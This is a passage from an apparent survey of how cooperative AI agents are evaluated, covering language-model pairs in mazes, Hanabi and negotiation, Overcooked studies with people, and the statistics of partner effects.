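When o3 played with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. They solved 52 per cent of the mazes in the first case and 31 per cent in the second. The kind of maze was the same in both, so an evaluator who tested only one order would have misjudged the pair.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to imitation. When GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its format. o3 still suggested coordinates, but no longer tried to put the whole map together and planned only the next move or so. When o3 started, GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's format instead. The first message therefore sets a convention for the rest of the conversation, and a strong model may follow it even when it is a poor one.

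Davidson and colleagues tested the importance of the opening by letting o3 begin and then handing its side of the conversation to a second copy of the weaker model. A single message from o3 raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only half of the map at that point. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models helped less the longer they had already talked. These results support the idea that early messages matter, but they don't isolate the effect of format, because o3's opening also contained clearer information about the maze.

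Speaking order doesn't affect every pair (o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 in both orders), but it can change how two models compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each played with Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1. Both averaged about 0.76 when they spoke second, but when they spoke first, Gemini stayed at 0.76 and Claude fell to 0.65. Averaging over both orders, as Wolski and colleagues do, gives a fair overall comparison, but the separate scores are more useful to someone who knows which model will start.

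### Solving alone and solving together

A mixed pair may fail because the task is hard or because working together is hard. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated the two with eleven models and 32 tasks. The tasks fall into three groups: spatial problems such as mazes, questions about networks such as family trees, and puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling meetings. The "tax" for a model is:

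collaboration tax = score alone with the whole problem − score of two copies with half each

They also gave one model both halves in the form that the two copies would see. This splits the tax into two parts:

cost of combining the halves = score alone with the whole problem − score alone with both halves

cost of working together = score alone with both halves − score of two copies with half each

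Combining the halves lowered a single model's score by only 0.026 to 0.048 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Working together lowered every model's score by three to ten times as much and accounted for 80 to 86 per cent of the total loss. So a model could usually work out the answer when it had all the information, but pairs often failed to bring that information together.

On average, the pairs lost 28 per cent of the score the model reached alone. The weakest models lost about half, and losses were largest on spatial tasks. But on the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one copy alone.

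In failed conversations, the agents tended to state facts that appeared in neither agent's half of the information, not ask for what they were missing, not write down the combined information, or accept an answer without checking it. In one game on a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around walls that weren't there.

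Adding an instruction against each fault to the prompt recovered about 38 per cent of the tax (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 24 to 52), so part of what looked like a limit of the models was due to the prompt. Sun and colleagues give the average gain as 0.079 points in their main results but 0.037 in an appendix, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain didn't come from longer conversations, since the average fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9.

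### Whether same-model results carry over

Sun and colleagues then paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1-nano, in both speaking orders. GPT-4.1-nano's own score was 0.352.

| Strong model | Its own score | Pair score, strong model first | Pair score, GPT-4.1-nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

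The paper's main text defines a model's "own score" as its score when paired with a copy of itself, but an appendix defines it as the model's score alone. The reported scores probably use the first definition, since 0.352 would be very low for tasks that Sun and colleagues chose because one model can solve them alone. If so, every mixed pair scored between its two models' self-play scores and closer to the stronger model's. The midpoints between the self-play scores would be 0.61, 0.64 and 0.58.

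The same four faults also distinguished failed conversations from successful ones in mixed pairs. Sun and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the loss from features of the conversation, such as its length and how much of their maps the agents shared. When fitted only to same-model pairs, it explained 41 per cent of the variation in loss among mixed pairs, compared with about 48 per cent among same-model pairs on tasks left out of the fitting.

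The advantage of letting the strong model start did not reappear. Which model started made almost no difference in two of the pairs, and GPT-5 did better when GPT-4.1-nano started. Sun and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the o3 example as a general rule. They also say their mixed-pair results show only that the pattern can occur. All three pairs contain the same weak model, and no pair contains two strong ones.

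### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Earlier Hanabi agents, such as the self-play agents in the Other-Play paper, often saw their scores collapse with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) found no such collapse in teams that mixed two language models. Over games with two to five players, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between the two.

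Language models may avoid the collapse because they play from general knowledge of the game and reason about each hint, instead of relying on a code learned with one partner. Their scores also had less room to fall, since they were already far below those of the trained agents in self-play. The absolute scores aren't fully comparable with those from studies with stricter scoring, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after it loses its last life.

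The result comes from one pair of models, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both now superseded, and every mixed team had exactly one Grok 3 Mini. The paper's introduction says that mixed teams "reliably" score between the two models' own scores, but the results section more accurately calls the evidence preliminary. In five-player games, replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini added about 1.7 points. If each player contributed equally, the replacement would add only about 0.7, a fifth of the 3.6-point difference between the models. Grok 3 Mini may have helped its teammates play better, but with ten games for each team size, chance could also explain the larger gain.

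### How prompts change the agent

The same study shows that changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the partner. Ramesh and colleagues used three prompts. The first gives only the basic state of the game. The second adds strategy advice, lists what each card could still be, and asks the model to calculate probabilities. The third requires the model to keep its own notes about what every player knows.

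Grok 3 Mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of the first two prompts. It averaged 16.1 points with the detailed prompt and 12.2 with the basic one, or 13.2 excluding one early loss. Averaged over all team sizes, the detailed prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.4 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1 and Grok 3's by 3.9. When models had to keep their own notes instead of receiving the lists, o4-mini's score fell by about 3.7 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 2.1. The mixed teams played with this third prompt, so the gap between their members was about 3.6 points instead of roughly 2.

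Differences in set-up can also make published scores hard to compare. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 in two-player Hanabi on an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. SPIN-Bench didn't report how many games it ran, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the difference.

Evaluators must also decide how a model receives its partner's messages. Commercial services are usually designed for conversations between an assistant and a user. If the partner's messages arrive as if from a user, the model may agree too readily, because developers train it to be helpful to users. Davidson and colleagues therefore told each model that the user was only passing on messages from another agent, and labelled those messages. They also told the agents in the prompt that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged the agents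 from writing out their maps.

### Negotiation in PieArena

In the maze and in Hanabi, both partners want the same result. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated over a job offer, a patent-style licence and the price of a contractor's work. Each side knows its own payoffs and what it would get without a deal. The main result is the share each side wins of the surplus, which is the total gain both sides make over having no deal. In each negotiation, every model played each role six times against every other model.

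The rating model uses the Bradley-Terry curve but predicts a share of the surplus instead of a chance of winning. For the player in the first role:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d = own rating − partner's rating ± speaking-order effect + role effect

Zhu and colleagues add the speaking-order effect if the player in the first role speaks first and subtract it otherwise. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating to zero. GPT-5's rating is 0.22, so it should win about 55.5 per cent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving aside speaking order and role.

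Speaking first was a slight disadvantage here. The estimated effect was −0.109, so the first speaker in an otherwise even negotiation would get about 47 per cent. Roles mattered more than speaking order. In the price negotiation, one role had an advantage of 0.47, which is larger than GPT-5's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash and would give that role about 62 per cent of the surplus between equal models. A table would therefore be seriously misleading if some models had played the better role more often. Leaving both effects out of the rating model made its predictions worse.

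Zhu and colleagues then repeated the tournament with added software in two parts. One tracks what the partner seems to want, and the other sets goals and tactics for each round. The table gives some of the overall ratings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Rating without software | Rank | Rating with software | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 1 | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) | 1 |
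| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | 3 | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.04) | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 (fixed) | 4 | 0 (fixed) | 7 |
| Grok 3 | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) | 5 | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) | 8 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) | 6 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | −0.36 (−0.46 to −0.26) | 13 | −0.29 (−0.40 to −0.18) | 12 |

Without the software, Grok 3 ranked fifth and GPT-5.2 third, but their ratings were nearly equal. With it, Grok 3 was clearly ahead. This doesn't show that the software made GPT-5.2 worse, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating is fixed at zero in both tournaments, and any other model's rating falls if it gains less from the software than Gemini does.

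The type of negotiation changed the ranking too. Without the software, Claude Opus 4.5 came first when the models negotiated several issues at once but 11th when they negotiated only a price.

Self-play can't measure how well a model bargains, because two copies of it each win half of the surplus on average. Zhu and colleagues instead used self-play to measure how much surplus the copies created together in another job negotiation. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent of the maximum, the third-lowest result of the 13 models, although Opus 4.5 led the cross-play ranking for negotiations over several issues. Copies of GPT-5 reached 96 per cent, but GPT-5 came fourth in that ranking. The negotiations weren't identical, but the results are consistent with a difference between enlarging a surplus and winning a large share of it.

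### When the partner is a copy

A language model may behave differently if told that its partner is a copy of itself, which would take one line in its prompt. Recognising teammates helped the colluding programs in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, and a team in the Concordia contest built an agent to detect its own copies. The prompts in the maze experiments and in *The Collaboration Tax* describe the partner just as another agent. Their same-model results therefore show only how well two copies work together when neither is told that the other is a copy.

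Knowing that its partner is a copy of itself could make a large difference to how a model acts when their interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model might expect its copy to reason as it does and make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 3 points and defecting only 1. But commercial models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same prompt differently. The copies may also have different instructions from different owners.

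An evaluator can separate the effect of playing with a copy from the effect of being told that the partner is a copy. Each model would play with a copy of itself and with a different model. With each partner, the evaluator would tell the model that it was playing with a copy, tell it that it was playing with a different model, or tell it nothing about the partner. A change in score when only the description changes would show that the model is responding to what it was told, while a change when only the partner changes would come from how compatible the two models are.

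### Partners that disappear

Knight and colleagues could rerun Axelrod's tournament more than forty years later because its programs had survived. Most partners in language-model studies are commercial models that run only on the developer's computers. Once the developer withdraws a model, nobody else can test a new agent with it. Saved conversations show what the old model wrote, but not how it would have answered a new partner.

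Developers have superseded almost every model in the mixed pairs described here, including all the models in the maze matrix, both Hanabi models, all 13 in PieArena, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-nano in *The Collaboration Tax*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also in *The Collaboration Tax*, is more recent. These scores therefore don't measure how well the current leading models work together. The weaknesses may have shrunk, since stronger models lost less in both the maze and *The Collaboration Tax*, but only testing new pairs would show by how much.

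A newer model from the same developer isn't a reliable substitute for an old partner. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Over four generations, the rate of cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's. The 1.5 per cent figure is for GPT-5 Nano, a small model, so size may explain part of the fall. Behaviour in coordination games varied much less between models. Replacing a withdrawn partner with its successor is therefore riskier in a game like the prisoner's dilemma than in one where the players only need to match each other's choices.

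Scripted partners remain available for longer. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) paired language models with 240 established strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the models did as well as the best of them or better. Anyone with the code can repeat such a test with a new model, though the strategies can't hold a conversation. Models with downloadable weights can converse, and they can also be reused in later tests if researchers keep the exact version, prompt and software. Davidson and colleagues included 15 such models in their study but mainly used commercial services for their mixed pairs.

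A rating scale can outlast its reference model if the old and new pools of models overlap. If Gemini 2.5 Flash were no longer available, new models could still be rated on the PieArena scale by playing some of the other 12, whose ratings relative to Gemini are known. Evaluators would have to run those games while some of the 12 were still available, and use more than one of them in case a new model did unusually well or badly with a particular partner.

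## Whether scores with artificial partners predict results with people

Hu and colleagues offered cross-play as a cheap substitute for testing agents with people. To check the substitute, researchers can rank the same agents twice, once by their results with artificial partners and once by their results with people, and compare the two orders. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

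r = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averages 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Results with people can mean the team's score or the person's opinion of the partner. The two don't always agree, so scores with a pool of artificial partners might predict one but not the other.

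### Rankings in two Overcooked kitchens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for *ZSC-Eval*, whose artificial partners each prefer particular behaviours. They had valid data from 145 people, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. The published comparison ranks five training methods by score. One of them, COLE, keeps adding partners during training to cover those the agent can't yet work with. These are the rankings for the kitchen called Counter Circuit:

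| Method | People | ZSC-Eval partners | Imitations of people | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scores with the ZSC-Eval partners ranked the agents in the same order as scores with people. A developer who tested only with self-play partners would have chosen COLE, which came fourth with people.

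The correlation for self-play partners is still slightly positive. Two methods are each off by three places, so the sum of d² is 9 + 9 = 18 and r = 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. But the self-play method came last with every kind of partner in both kitchens, which is easy to predict without a sophisticated test. Without that method, n is 4 and the same errors give r = 1 − 108/60 = −0.80. The table shows all the correlations with and without the self-play method.

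| Partners | Coordination Ring, all five | Coordination Ring, without self-play | Counter Circuit, all five | Counter Circuit, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of people | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The ZSC-Eval partners still best predict how methods rank with people, and this is unlikely to be luck. Random rankings of the four methods in each kitchen would match the rankings with people this well or better only about once in 82 attempts. But the evidence covers four serious methods in two kitchens of one game, and ranks don't show whether the methods' scores were close.

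In Coordination Ring, Hidden-utility Self-Play ranked second with the ZSC-Eval partners but third with people. The overlap between its training partners and the ZSC-Eval partners could have raised its rank. However, it also ranked second with partners that imitate people, so the overlap may not be the cause.

### A method that came first with both kinds of partner

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a new training method with 40 people. The method penalises training partners for entering certain game states, such as standing in a particular spot. Each partner has to find another way to do its job, and the agent learns to work with all of them. Every participant played 35 one-minute games of Overcooked, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method had produced the agent.

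State blocking earned the highest score in all five kitchens, both with people and with imitations of people. It also had the highest cross-play score between seeds in four kitchens. In the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents averaged 499 points and state blocking averaged 493. Tuning may explain part of the cross-play lead, because Kang and colleagues chose two of their method's settings separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured cross-play. The human games weren't part of that tuning, so they are a more independent test.

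Agreement between cross-play and human scores is harder to judge for the other methods. The paper plots the human scores but also lists the average number of soups delivered per game with a person. The table compares these counts with the cross-play scores, which are averaged here over the five kitchens. GAMMA trains with partners drawn from a model of many playing styles, and E3T trains with a partner that mixes sensible and random moves.

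| Method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 108 | 2.1 |

The seventh method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains agents in many different kitchens. It averaged 156 points in cross-play, but the delivery counts leave it out.

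The same method came first in cross-play and with people, but the rankings of the other five are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. This overstates the disagreement, because the cross-play average is dominated by one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play earned 499 points and Maximum Entropy Population only 64. If we leave that kitchen out, self-play drops to last place in cross-play, which matches its result with people. Cross-play was still a poor guide to the order below first place, since E3T remains fifth of six despite coming second with people. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the counts include soups that the person delivered.

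### A six-point lead that disappeared in Hanabi

The best-known case of people disliking a good artificial partner comes from Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had each participant play one series of games with a rule-based program and another with a trained agent, without saying which was which. The rule-based program, SmartBot, follows common human conventions. The other agent was trained using Other-Play with the extra task of predicting its own cards, the combination that had scored 22 points in cross-play.

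The two kinds of team scored about the same. But according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants generally found the trained agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. The agents first played with one another and with other published Hanabi programs, for 125 games per pairing.

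| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play + AUX | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play + AUX | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | – | 6.2 |
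| Random player | 1.2 | – | 1.6 |

With artificial partners from other methods, Other-Play leads SmartBot by 6 points. In the 2021 experiment, that lead was nowhere to be seen.

Each participant in the new study played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was for practice. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a high-scoring partner. After each set of games, they rated the partner on questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and six of the answers made up a teamwork rating.

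Other-Play and Any-Play agents had the highest cross-play scores with agents made by other methods, but they scored lower with people than Off-Belief agents did and received lower teamwork ratings. This contradicts Lucas and Allen's assumption that people would prefer agents with high inter-algorithm scores. The results for the Off-Belief agents also settle a question left open in 2021 by showing that people can prefer a trained agent to a rule-based one.

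Off-Belief agents may suit people because these agents rely on the literal content of hints. Most participants were not experienced players (148 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi below 4 out of 7), so they probably gave and expected fairly literal hints. Siu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The result may also depend on the pool. Off-Belief Learning averaged 13.5 points with other agents in Siu and colleagues' pool, compared with 5.2 in Lucas and Allen's. Siu and colleagues used the public agents they could find and avoided choosing a pool to fit the result, but they acknowledge that different partners could have produced a stronger or weaker link with human ratings. Their findings are therefore evidence against using whatever agents are available as a stand-in for people, but they don't rule out using a pool built for that purpose, like the one in *ZSC-Eval*.

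### What the correlations with human ratings mean

Siu and colleagues also calculated how well each measure predicted the teamwork ratings, with and without the random player.

| Measure | All agents | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
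| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The random player has the same effect here as the self-play baseline in Overcooked. Everybody rated it badly and it scored badly with every partner, so including it raises the correlation for cross-play with other methods from 0.05 (not statistically significant) to 0.37.

The other correlations look weak, but they understate how well a measure might rank the agents, because Siu and colleagues compared each person's rating with the agent's average score. People disagree about the same agent, and an average score can't predict those disagreements. If differences between agents explained 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, a measure that predicted every agent's average rating perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.10 = 0.32. The significance tests, however, overstate the evidence, because the hundreds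 of ratings they use cover only eight agents. Adding a ninth could change the correlations considerably.

These limits also affect the paper's most surprising claim, that an agent's score with other AI predicts its teamwork rating better than its score with people does. For self-play, the claim holds only when counting the random player. Without that player, the score with people predicts the rating better, at 0.20 against 0.17 for self-play. Cross-play within a method predicts it slightly better still, at 0.23, but that figure covers only the five trained agents, because the rule-based programs have no seeds to vary. The data support the more modest conclusion that people's opinion of a partner depends only partly on the score.

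### The score and the experience of playing

People seem to react strongly to moves that look senseless. Siu and colleagues gave participants a button to press whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent were for cards that the agent's information already showed were unplayable. Playing such a card loses the team a life and gains nothing. In games between AIs, Other-Play and Any-Play made this mistake more often than the other agents, but the rates were only about 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 per cent for the Off-Belief agents.

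Discarding a card known to be playable is another obvious mistake. Agents that made it more often were rated lower for teamwork, by about 9 points on the 35-point scale for each additional percentage point of such discards. This is a correlation across seven agents that differ in many other ways, although Siu and colleagues describe it as an effect. The 9-point drop is also an extrapolation, because none of the agents made the mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves.

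A rare mistake barely lowers a cross-play score, because the team can lose a card or a life and still finish with a high score. But a person may stop trusting the partner after seeing one such mistake. Other artificial agents keep playing the same way, unless their designers trained them to respond to unreliable partners.

In Overcooked, opinions and scores agreed better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents were generally consistent with the scores. But participants were told in the instructions that they would rank the agents by performance, and they could see the score during play, which may explain much of the agreement. In the study by Kang and colleagues, participants rated how well they and the agent had coordinated on a scale from 1 to 7. State blocking received the highest ratings and the highest scores, and it had the fewest collisions per delivery.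 The collision measure isn't independent of the score, because doubling the number of deliveries halves it even if the number of collisions stays the same.

Ratings of an agent are easier to interpret when participants also play with another person. If they rate their human partners poorly too, the low ratings may be due to the game rather than the agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based program and a trained agent.

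### Building better imitations of people

Better imitations of human players could make human-like tests practical to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four imitations for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained a network to predict each player's next move, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live.

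To make the imitation more reliable in situations missing from the recordings, they then let it practise with copies of itself. To keep it from replacing its human habits with a private code, they trained it to minimise

(1 − λ) × the usual self-play loss + λ × the difference from the original imitation

The self-play loss falls as the agent learns to score more points. The difference is zero when the new agent gives every move the same probability as the original imitation of human play did, and it grows as their choices diverge. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the agent is trained only to score points, to 1, where it is trained only to match the imitation.

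Dizdarević and colleagues paired the finished agents with the original imitations, tested how well the agents predicted human moves in unseen games, and compared how the agents and the recorded players gave and used hints. They report that the agents outperformed pure imitation and remained human-like. These checks show that the agents resemble recorded play. None involved a live human partner, so they don't show that another agent's score with these agents predicts its score with people.

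They also tried to stop developers from tailoring agents to the test. The imitations stay on a server, and developers must register an experiment in advance to play 1,000 games with them. Developers can train on only 3,079 of the recorded games. A public leaderboard shows the mean and median scores. This compromise addresses the dilemma Canaan and colleagues described by making the test repeatable without publishing the partners.

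The first agents tested included Off-Belief Learning, Fictitious Co-Play, a best response to an imitation of people, and a player based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude from the results that it is still very difficult to use existing methods to produce agents that play well with people in games where players can't see everything.

The imitations represent a particular group of people, because all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the website learn and combine. The published two-player games average 23.4 points, and the lowest score is 13. No team in these games lost all three lives, since that would have scored zero under the rules used. Most participants in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues were much less experienced. An agent could do well with one group and badly with the other, and both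 results would be correct.

Siu and colleagues also object to agents trained on human games because recordings of people playing with each other probably don't show how someone plays after losing trust in an AI partner. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their imitations of human players take the whole game so far into account, so they can respond to a partner with different conventions. But the imitations can only learn such responses from their training games, and if people rarely lost trust in each other on hanab.live, those games contained few examples.

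### A planned study with 100 people

Simmons and colleagues, who trained spacecraft-landing agents with partners that had human-like limits, have designed a study to test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people. The study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place when they published the plan. Each of 100 participants will play 20 games of about ten seconds alone, 20 with each of four types of agent, and 20 more alone.

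In the pilot study, people's average scores differed by several hundred points, which could easily hide a difference between agents. The planned analysis therefore compares the agents within each participant's own results. It uses a mixed-effects model, which separates several sources of variation:

score = overall average + effect of the training method + participant's skill + quality of the particular agent + remaining variation

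Simmons and colleagues will train ten agents with each method and have ten participants play with each agent, so that they can estimate the quality of particular agents. This makes them less likely to mistake an unusually good training run for a good method. The effects of the training run and the method are harder to separate in the studies by Wang, Zhang and colleagues and Siu and colleagues, although Kang and colleagues did use five seeds per method.

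The cross-play results leave little for the new study to confirm. With unfamiliar kinds of partner, the new method's agents clearly outperformed only those from ordinary joint training, by 27.5 points, and did about as well as those from population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play. If joint training also comes last with people, that will be weak support for cross-play, as self-play's last place was in Overcooked. A clear winner among the other three methods would be more informative, because it would reveal a difference that cross-play did not show.

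Participants will also rank the four types of agent, rate how much the best and worst supported the way they wanted to play, and say whether they would rather have played alone. Cross-play has no equivalent of the last question because it only compares partners with each other.

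## What a cross-play score shows about general social competence

General social competence is the ability to do well with many kinds of partner, in many kinds of task, by adjusting to each one. A high cross-play score shows this ability only if the partner pool represents the partners the agent is likely to meet, the agent earned its score by adjusting to its partners, and the ability carries over to tasks outside the test.

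Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely check the assumption about the pool by testing cross-play rankings directly against results with people. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging any ranking by its predictive validity, which is its correlation with the ranking in new conditions. They cite a contest among 149 teams whose agents handled industrial maintenance. In the planning track, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, though with so few teams the true figure could lie anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45.

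The contest didn't vary the agents' partners, but an evaluator could calculate the same correlation for cross-play by ranking the agents once with some families of partners and again with the rest. A low correlation would be a clear warning that the ranking may not hold with new partners, while a high one would be reassuring only about partners like those in the second group.

### Agent, partner and fit

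An average also hides where the points came from. Take the earlier table in which agent A scores 10 with partner X and 2 with partner Y, while B scores 5 and 6. Each score splits into four parts:

score = overall mean + agent effect + partner effect + fit

The agent effect is the agent's average score minus the overall mean, and the partner effect is calculated the same way from the partner's average. Fit is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects, so it is specific to that pair.

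| Pair | Score | Overall mean | Agent effect | Partner effect | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with X | 10 | 5.75 | +0.25 | +1.75 | +2.25 |
| A with Y | 2 | 5.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| B with X | 5 | 5.75 | −0.25 | +1.75 | −2.25 |
| B with Y | 6 | 5.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 | +2.25 |

Fit is nine times as large as the agent effect. Fit accounts for 62 per cent of the variance in scores (the average squared difference from the mean), partners for 37 per cent and agents for less than 1 per cent. A has the higher average, but that is almost no help in predicting which agent will do better with a given partner. These figures give X and Y equal weight, and other weights would change them.

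Fit is hard to tell from luck because both end up in the remainder. Suppose scores for the same pair vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 points. In a table with two agents and two partners, the standard error of each effect is then 2/√n, where n is the number of games per pair. With one game per pair, the error is 2 points, so a fit of 2.25 could easily be chance. With 100 games per pair, the error is 0.2, which is small enough to rule out chance for the fit but not for the agent effect of 0.25.

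Psychologists have used the same split for decades. Kenny (2021) says he and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s to study how people see one another. In this model, how much Mary likes John depends on how much she likes people in general, how much people in general like him, and how she feels about him in particular. Researchers can have everyone in a group rate everyone else, which gives a cross-play matrix without its diagonal. They can also split the group in two and have each half rate the other, much as an evaluator pairs agents under test with a separate partner pool.

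The pair often accounts for a large part of the variation. *TripleR* (Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle), a guide to software for the model, attributes 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in liking to the pair, 10 to 20 per cent to the person who does the liking, and about the same to the person liked. In a later note, Kenny (2021) puts the pair's part at 57 per cent for liking and 42 per cent for ratings of people's traits. According to both sources, a single measurement can't separate this part from error. The percentages can't be applied to games, because liking someone isn't the same as working well with them, but they are a reason to measure fit before describing an agent as generally good with others.

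### Agents scored in both positions

The model also separates how people treat others from how others treat them. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, did something similar for four agents by scoring each one both as the agent under test and as the partner. The game is a version of Overcooked in which players make burritos. BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent plan with a language model, while GAMMA and TALENTS learned by reinforcement learning. These are the scores in a kitchen called Open:

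| Agent under test | BayesBeliefAgent as partner | ProAgent as partner | GAMMA as partner | TALENTS as partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBeliefAgent | 720 | 853 | 779 | 1,917 | 1,067 |
| ProAgent | 827 | 561 | 853 | 1,934 | 1,044 |
| GAMMA | 608 | 1,699 | 441 | 1,262 | 1,003 |
| TALENTS | 1,034 | 1,305 | 1,160 | 1,391 | 1,222 |
| Average | 797 | 1,105 | 808 | 1,626 | |

(The paper gives GAMMA's average as a partner as 783, but the four scores average 808.) The averages for the agents under test, in the right-hand column, differ by at most 220 points, while the averages for the partners, in the bottom row, differ by up to 829. By the formula above, the agent under test accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in this table, the partner for 55 per cent, and fit and chance for the other 42 per cent. An evaluator who reported only the right-hand column would therefore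 rank the agents by the smallest part of the variation.

These averages include each agent's games with its own copy, which affects the ranking. BayesBeliefAgent leads ProAgent by 24 points only because ProAgent scored poorly with its own copy. ProAgent scored slightly higher with GAMMA and with TALENTS, the two partners that are new to both agents. None of these gaps means much, because the standard deviations are several hundred points.

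TALENTS looks like an outstanding partner, but the two players share one reward, so the table can't show which of them earned it. BayesBeliefAgent and TALENTS scored 1,917 together in one seating and 1,034 in the other. Only seating and chance can explain the difference. If the seats were equivalent and every pair played enough games, each agent would have the same average in both positions.

The two positions are more informative in games with separate rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects scores well with partners that always cooperate, but is a terrible partner. The evaluator has to record the partners' rewards to detect this, as Leibo and colleagues did in Melting Pot.

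### Separating team skill from task skill

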